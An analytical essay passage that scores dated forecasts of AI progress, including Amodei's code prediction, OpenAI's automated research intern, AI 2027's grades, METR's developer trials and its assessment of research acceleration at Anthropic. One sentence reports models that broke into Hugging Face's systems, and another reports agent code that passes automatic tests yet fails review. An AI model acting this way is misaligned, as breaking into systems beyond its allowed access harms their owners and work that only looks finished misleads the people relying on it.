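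Even so, the errors in the mathematics forecasts are too large to dismiss. Researchers corrected their forecast date for the Putnam competition before the event. By 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of matching the best entrants within ten years, as they did for most tasks. They did not correct their forecast for the open problems in time.

### How the dates moved between surveys

Researchers often moved their predicted dates later even as AI improved. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the milestones across surveys and found that researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers still thought AI was years away from writing good history essays and answering simple factual questions better than experts.

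The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. Over the same months, the forecast dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

It is hard to see why a year's news would bring the forecast date for HLMI 13 years closer but the dates for the next few milestones only one year closer. Researchers may have learned something general, such as that a single method could handle many kinds of task. They may also have been caught up in the excitement about ChatGPT. The revised forecast shows that people changed their minds, but we won't know which date was better until HLMI arrives.

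The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in Europe put this 80 years away, those from Asia 109 years and those from North America 124. Ten years later, some AI researchers expect it to take two or three more years. If they are even roughly right, the respondents' forecast for their own job will be one of the survey's worst errors.

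### Whether the errors changed direction

The evidence only partly supports the view that AI researchers were too optimistic before the 1980s and have been too cautious since 2016. The evidence for the early period comes mostly from a few founders, while the more typical scientists in the 1972 poll leaned toward caution. There is also a long gap in the record. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and he knows of no survey on its timing between 1972 and 2005. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs built for narrow jobs.

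Recently, researchers have been too cautious mainly about text, code and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and forecasters with strong general records underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. In robotics, however, the 2016 respondents were too optimistic. They gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, but Levermore found no such robot a year after that.

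The most recent scored forecasts show no clear bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for that year's benchmarks in AI research and development was mostly accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were not typical researchers, since half expected HLMI by 2030 and Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. They also forecast only one year ahead. Still, unlike Simon's generation, these people with very short timelines got the next year about right.

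Public statements by famous individuals can still err on the early side. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need them. I think the kind of forecast matters at least as much as the decade. Prominent people who announce a date for the end of some kind of human work have tended to be too early, while researchers answering confidential surveys about specific intellectual tasks have lately tended to be too late. Researchers' current predictions of their own redundancy are mostly public announcements, but they concern the kind of work on which the surveys were too cautious, so neither record fits them well enough to show whether they are too early or too late.

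### "They have always been wrong"

Human-level AI has not arrived, so any predicted date that has passed was bound to be too early. Skeptics often cite researchers' failed predictions, which go back to the 1950s, as evidence that current ones will fail too, but their list leaves out the people who correctly answered "more than fifty years" in 1972.

The run of failed forecasts will continue until human-level AI arrives, whether that happens in 2030 or 2130. We would have seen the same failures by now in either case, so they are not by themselves evidence for the later date.

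The failed forecasts are better evidence about the forecasters. Simon and Good named near dates for human-level AI when it was at least half a century away, so they were evidently willing to do so without good grounds. If today's researchers reason as they did, their near dates deserve little weight. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that the core of human intelligence lay in playing great chess, and that the rest would follow once a machine could play it. An AI researcher in 2026 who is impressed by how well a model writes code could be making the same mistake. But today's researchers can watch a machine do a large part of their work, which Simon could only imagine.

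AI researchers' forecasts have erred in both directions, so a listener should also allow for a wider range of outcomes rather than apply a fixed correction. If a friend always arrives twenty minutes after the time she gives, you can add twenty minutes, but that won't help if she is sometimes half an hour late and sometimes half an hour early. When a researcher says "two years", the listener should take seriously that the true figure could be much larger, but shouldn't convert it into twenty.

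These forecasts probably don't all belong to one record, though. Simon gave only his own opinion, and Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* shows that the later polls reached quite different groups. One was held at a 2006 conference whose guests included a group of graduate students and every living participant of the 1956 meeting that founded the field. Even the recent surveys mostly reached different people. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it after the 2016 survey. Simon's mistake is little reason to distrust a forecast by someone born after his deadline.

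Each generation of researchers faces the same difficulty in forecasting human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily have no track record of forecasting human-level AI itself. This was also true in 1960, and it is a reason for wide uncertainty about any predicted date.

Individual researchers can build up a record on narrower questions, and their forecasts differ a great deal. The same work describes a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said about 81%, and another quarter said about 30%. AI has since solved at least one, so an answer of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and an answer of 30% gets 0.49. A single question cannot show who is well calibrated, but treating all of these people as "AI researchers" with one shared record loses information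 that would help to tell them apart.

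## Scoring insiders' dated predictions about their own work

A few people at AI companies have made dated predictions about their own work, and some of those dates have passed. The predictions that have come due resemble today's more closely than Herbert Simon's do. There are too few to judge how well calibrated anyone is, but they show how large the errors have been and in which direction.

Scoring a prediction starts with its original words, because headlines often drop the qualifications. The scorer then settles the deadline and a test that an outsider could apply, preferably before looking up the outcome, since it is easy to pick the test that gives the answer you want. If the prediction failed, the scorer also checks whether it came true later, and when. A forecaster whose event arrived a month late probably understood the subject much better than one whose event arrived thirty years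 late, though both predictions missed.

### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank. Asked about jobs, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, and said that after a year "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, make the main design choices and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people had to do such things, he expected AI to make them more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, but gave no date.

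So Amodei did not predict that programmers would be redundant within a year. But Fortune (2025) reported a bold prediction "that could kill thousands of jobs". It also changed "the code" to "all the code produced" and, in a caption, changed "may" to "will".

The six months ended on September 10, 2025, but the prediction is hard to score because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant the whole software industry, he was clearly wrong. At the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but earlier figures from large companies were in the same range. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives over 25%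 of new code at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research, October 2025), he used public statements and private conversations with employees to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company-wide share was also closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and discarded.

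Amodei had meanwhile judged his prediction more favorably, telling Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many of its teams. Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks on such questions deserve little trust, and that precise claims in Anthropic's official documents deserve more.

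Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus gave a figure of over 90% of code contributions for September 2026. If the two figures were calculated in roughly the same way, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast. It may have done so slightly earlier, because its method of attributing code missed some of Claude's work.

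| Which code | Share written by AI near the deadline | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software companies | Roughly 20% to 40% | No reliable count | Missed |
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% | Over 90% in September 2026 | Missed by about 8 to 12 months |
| Anthropic, all useful code | Closer to 90% than to 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate | Close, but hard to check |

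Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. A forecast of "three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half, and he read it as giving a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt had expected failure, and thought he would have earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit. One bit means assigning the actual outcome twice the probability the other person did, so Greenblatt's own figure would have been a little over 70%. He then guessed that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months in all to reach 90%. It probably got there near the end of that range or just after, so his guess was, if anything, slightly too early.

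A listener who believed Amodei's March 2025 forecast, and took it to be about Anthropic, was wrong by about a year. Someone who dismissed the forecast and assumed the change would take until 2030 was wrong by more than three years. Early in 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade but far too wide for a six-month forecast.

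### Writing most of the code without replacing the programmer

Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would not have shown that AI had taken over that share of programmers' work. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, then starts using an AI agent that adds another 900 lines of charts and small tools she would never have bothered to make. AI now writes 90% of her code but has taken over none of her old work.

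AI has replaced some of the coding engineers used to do, but it has also increased the total amount of code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post that checked the forecast a year later, guessed without giving a count that AI was probably generating more than 90% of all new code. It also noted that people were using AI to create apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with that, since it puts daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. At most about 2% of that volume can replace what engineers used to write. Useful output may not have grown as much as the volume of code, because METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, warns that AI may write longer code for the same function and much code of little value.

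People who score predictions disagree about whether this matters. In a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a poor measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code, which is what Amodei was talking about. The second participant is right about the scoring, because the forecast must be judged by what Amodei said, though the first has a point that a listener who cares about jobs should have asked for a different forecast.

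Individual engineers relied on AI for more of their code than the company average and kept their jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, then in charge of Claude Code, had used that tool to write all his code for more than two months.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI gave two dates for automating its own research. Chief executive Sam Altman said on a livestream that the company thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Other reports made this sound firmer, with The Information calling the dates a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected and crediting it to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.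 Altman's "plausible" is too vague for a Brier score, but the first date has passed.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced, on schedule, that it had reached the first goal. But "intern-level" has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI chose the definition (well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long) and made the measurements itself.

Some of the evidence OpenAI published mainly shows how much its staff use AI. Before June, agents in the research organization ran for less time in total than people worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had risen to 5.7 by November. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to this count, and one researcher can run several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio measures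 how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The success rates are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But a researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the word "intern", since human interns also need help, but not a system that can be left alone for several days. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

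OpenAI also reported that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, and that one team stopped holding them. This change is harder to produce just by running more agents. Agents seem to have taken over some work that colleagues used to do for one another.

The fairest score is a success, though OpenAI was free to interpret the test. The company could make the 2028 goal easier to judge by publishing the test now. For example, it could commit to a test in which outside researchers choose twenty month-long projects and the system must finish a specified number without help.

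### When the forecaster can make the forecast come true

OpenAI can affect whether it meets its predicted dates, much as a builder can affect whether a house is ready by June. The builder's promise is some evidence that the house will be ready then, because the builder can send more workers if the job falls behind. But the promised date also reflects what the builder wants and can afford, as well as how hard the house is to build.

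OpenAI announced the two goals alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Investors who believe such a forecast may supply money that helps it come true.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats companies' efforts to automate AI research as a reason to expect automation soon. In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) lists companies with this goal, including the startup Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million. With hundreds of billions of dollars going to such companies, he writes, "We should surely expect at least some progress in this direction."

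Some progress is very likely, but money removes some obstacles better than others. A company can buy more chips and hire more engineers to fix whatever breaks. If automated research still needs an insight that nobody has had, the company can pay for more attempts but can't know in advance which one will work. For a reader who already knows about the spending, an announced date adds only what the company's staff know about how the work is going.

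Meeting a loosely defined goal on time adds even less evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had a 90% chance of announcing a successful "intern" on time if AI is going to automate AI research by 2030, and a 70% chance if it isn't, because some useful system would have fit the label anyway. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, and a reader who started at 20% should move to about 24%. If outsiders had instead set a demanding test in advance, and the chances of passing it were 60% and 15% in the same two cases, the ratio would be 4, and a pass should move the same reader from 20% to 50%.

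Companies can also influence the measure directly. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's share of AI-written code may be higher because employees use Claude as much as possible, partly to learn how to use it well and partly to test their own product. A manager who wants AI to write 90% of the code can get closer to that figure by telling employees to write less of it themselves. This would change how the company works, but the higher share would be weaker evidence of what Claude can do.

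Insiders who control the outcome they predict can also delay it. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it does not foresee being able to let Claude safely build new generations of its leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

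### AI 2027 and its authors' own grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop through 2027. In the story, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that machines far surpass people by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he was on its policy team, so he is not quite an insider predicting the end of his own job. The scenario is still useful because it contains many dated numbers about the automation of AI research.

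Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the first of these numbers. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and arrive around December 2027. An event due at the end of 2027 would slip to about the middle of 2029.

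The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate the score. A plain average of the fifteen predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They explain their method and publish the individual grades, so readers can redo the calculation.

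One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. It was 81% by the end of 2025, and by April 2026 a new Claude model had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, according to Clark, so AI passed 85% roughly six to ten months late. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

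Another result shows why it matters to keep the original version of a forecast. One of the project's graphs showed the predicted growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but the graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical path from the underlying model. The right grade for the published forecast is 66%, because readers in 2025 saw the graph, though the 104% is more relevant to whether the reasoning behind the forecast was sound.

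The most important number for AI researchers is how much AI speeds up their work, and its grade is the least certain. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the time they published the scenario. METR had since found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025. In a comment on the grades, the AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. AI's contribution had grown in the meantime, so the grade was "arguably" too harsh. Part of the apparent delay arose because the forecasters overestimated the speedup that existed when they made the forecast.

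Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their own dates later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their scenario's main predictions are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet, and the later dates don't show that the scenario has failed. They expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to rule the 2027 dates in or out.

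### Why the famous predictions are a poor sample

Amodei's forecast became famous partly because it was so bold, and bold forecasts are more likely to be too early. Suppose a hundred researchers make forecasts, and as many are too early as too late. If journalists report only the five earliest dates, nearly all the forecasts the public hears about will fail. Readers will conclude that researchers exaggerate, although the group as a whole did not.

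A complete record avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The overall success rate of 48% is less misleading than a selection of only successes or only failures, but without probabilities it doesn't show how good the forecasters are.

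Skeptics' statements belong in the sample too. In 2025 Ege Erdil, whose startup Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software under the supervision of one engineer, who thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Erdil's remark can't be scored because "very far" isn't a date, but it now looks less accurate than Amodei's. Few people quote it, because statements that something won't happen soon rarely make headlines.

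### Forecasts still open

Clark has published the clearest forecast by someone at a leading AI company. In May 2026, he estimated a 30% chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The 60% is Clark's personal estimate, though some people attribute it to Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also credits it to him, and describes Anthropic's own claim as "early signs" that AI is helping to build itself.

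The two probabilities also imply a third. Clark gives the event a 30% chance of happening in 2028 and a 70% chance of not happening by the end of 2027. If it hasn't happened by then, his probability for 2028 should be 30 / 70, or about 43%. If he still says 60% in January 2028, he will have become more confident about 2028 after the event failed to happen in 2027, and he should be able to explain why.

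Clark also writes that if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI will have shown a fundamental deficiency that people must overcome with new inventions. Few forecasters say so clearly what a failed prediction would mean, but Clark defines the event itself loosely. At one point he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, and at another a model that is able to train its successor. A company could meet the first description with just a persuasive argument, but it would have to demonstrate the second.

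Clark's position at Anthropic adds less weight to his estimate than one might expect, because he says he reasons primarily from public information, and he cites published test scores and research papers. His estimate is also mostly about other people's jobs, since his background is in journalism and policy.

Avital Balwit made a more personal prediction in 2024, when she was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. She opens her essay *My Last Five Years of Work* by writing that the next three years might be the last in which she works. The opening implies 2027 and the title implies 2029, but because she wrote "might", she wouldn't be wrong if she were still working after either date. Whether she is employed in 2030 won't settle whether AI could do her job, since she might keep working even if it could, or retire because she had become rich enough. The essay is better evidence of what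 someone close to the technology was taking seriously than of when automation will arrive. It is also not fully independent of Clark's forecast, since he thanks Balwit for commenting on his draft.

| Forecaster | Event | Date and probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avital Balwit, 2024 | She no longer works | "Might" be 2027 or 2029 | No clear test |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any remote job | 70% to 80%, between March 2027 and March 2029 | Give AI remote jobs that take people weeks or months |
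| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | "Plausible" by March 2028 | OpenAI's own judgment, unless it agrees to an outside test |
| Ryan Greenblatt, October 2025 | Full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company | 50% by about the start of 2032 | See whether engineers still contribute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 50% by 2029 | See whether programmers still improve the result |
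| Eli Lifland, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 50% by the early 2030s | The same test |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | A demonstration at full scale |

In its prospectus, Anthropic added a vaguer forecast that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Anthropic gives no probability, and warns that because its data arrive late, it might recognize such an acceleration only after it has happened.

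## Testing whether researchers can tell how much AI already does for them

Researchers who predict their own redundancy are often extending a trend they have felt at work. If AI used to save them an hour a day and now saves them half the week, they may expect it to take over the rest soon. This experience is also the main thing insiders have that outsiders lack. If they misjudge how much AI helps them today, their forecasts start from a wrong estimate.

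A self-reported speedup is a worker's own estimate of how many times faster AI makes their work. Estimating this is harder than it sounds because the worker has to compare how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI. A programmer who fixed a bug with AI in forty minutes can only guess how long it would have taken by hand.

### The trial of 2025

A randomized trial can measure how AI affects the time work takes, rather than relying on people's guesses. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Because chance alone determined which tasks allowed AI, a large difference in average time between the two groups of tasks would show AI's effect.

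METR also asked the programmers how much time they expected AI to save and, when they had finished, how much they thought it had saved. Specialists in economics and machine learning made predictions about the result too.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics specialists, in advance | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists, in advance | 38% less | 62 minutes |
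| The programmers, in advance | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

Everyone predicted that AI would speed up the work, but it slowed the programmers down. The programmers' forecast was closer than the outside specialists', but doing the work barely changed their estimate of the time saved, which fell from 24% to 20%. Chance in a small trial can't explain the gap between their estimate and the result. METR (2026) gives a range of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, and even at 2%, a 100-minute task would have taken 102 minutes, while the programmers believed it took 80.

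One possible cause is that AI's work looks finished long before it is. METR (2025) later ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks and found that its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Programmers may remember how quickly the AI wrote the code better than how long they spent fixing it.

The programmers who were slowed by 19% used models from early 2025, and few of them had much practice working with AI, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps an Anthropic researcher in late 2026. The trial is still relevant because it showed that skilled people can be wrong by about 40 percentage points about AI's effect on work they know well. The programmers took 119% as long with AI as without it but believed they took 80% as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether that factor would be the same for other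 people or newer tools.

### Why the second trial gave no reliable figure

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. When METR published them in February 2026, it warned that they did not reliably show how much AI was helping programmers.

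The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. More programmers than before refused to do half of their tasks without it, even for $50 an hour on projects they chose themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower rate probably put some people off too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

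This could hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so it reduces the total from 200 hours to 110. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no effect.

Time had also become hard to track, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

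The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, since people gave up money to avoid working without it. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the first trial had shown that people can like a tool that slows them down. One of the original programmers gave "I really like using AI!" as a reason for hesitating to return.

### Speed and value

Without a reliable trial, METR had to rely more on self-reports, so it tried to ask better questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed (how long their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers).

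The speedup on a task and the gain to the whole project differ most when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of 20 has done that task 20 times faster, but her project may have gained almost nothing if she would never have made the chart by hand.

The median answer was 3 times for the question about speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Interviewers will therefore tend to hear a larger number if they ask researchers how much faster they work than if they ask how much more they achieve, and the question about speed is the more natural one to ask.

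People also don't seem to have a precise number in mind. METR worded two of the value questions so that their answers should match, and was surprised by a clear gap between them. Most answers were reasonably consistent overall, but this consistency only shows that respondents had a stable impression, as the programmers in the 2025 trial also did.

METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed on at least two of the questions that AI multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. It examined public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. It had doubts about two others. One respondent probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It knew too little about the remaining two to judge. In this informal check, METR found no clear case of a tenfold gain in value.

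METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the errors METR had found in its trial, or overcorrected. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. If that is right, people can improve their estimates by learning how others went wrong, and an insider who says they have done this deserves somewhat more trust.

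The respondents were not a representative sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its own staff and their contacts were far more likely to answer. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more eager to reply.

### The survey of 16 Anthropic employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not come close to automating AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

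Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance that a junior colleague's job would be automatable within three months would have given the same result as sixteen who saw a 1% chance.

Five of the 16 had originally given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It did not contact people whose answers implied that the model was weak. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", according to METR's summary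 of its original review.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people who had spent little time using a model could judge what it might do with better tools.

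METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating research. So Anthropic's staff probably answered correctly, but the survey was weak evidence of that.

The errors here would have made AI look weaker, whereas those of the programmers in the 2025 trial made it look stronger, so simply marking down everything insiders say about AI would not correct for both. If Anthropic's account of the follow-ups is correct, up to five of the 16 had misread a written definition or changed their minds once they thought about it, and interview answers are not followed up in this way.

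### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of asking people how fast they feel they are working. This measure, called research acceleration, is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. METR published an estimate of it on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

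METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people who worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the data also included forecasts of a future model's performance.

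*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the project. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

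Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only tasks where an evaluator can state exactly what the model has to do and grade the result, which excludes deciding which research project to pursue.

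The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, a change from 10 points a year to 19 would be a 1.9-fold acceleration. METR included models that Anthropic never released, and dated them by when most employees could use them. An outsider who saw only public releases would have missed these data points.

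| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows the results when METR changes its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is spread, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

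The starting period also matters because Anthropic went through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later pace look faster. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models have also begun to max out many of the tests, so the index may become less informative.

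### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought other non-AI factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest of these. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

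If the pace has doubled, Anthropic makes two units of progress in the time it used to take to make one. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, it added 0.8 units, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. At a true pace of 1.3 times the old one, the same share comes to 0.24 units, and at 3 times it comes to 1.6. These estimates of AI's contribution differ by a factor of more than six even with the share fixed at 80%, and METR calls that figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff also disagreed about the share.

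METR also reported that AI could not yet do much by itself to advance the core parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that it might soon be able to. So the acceleration METR measured came mainly from people using AI, and most of those people were still necessary.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR said the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

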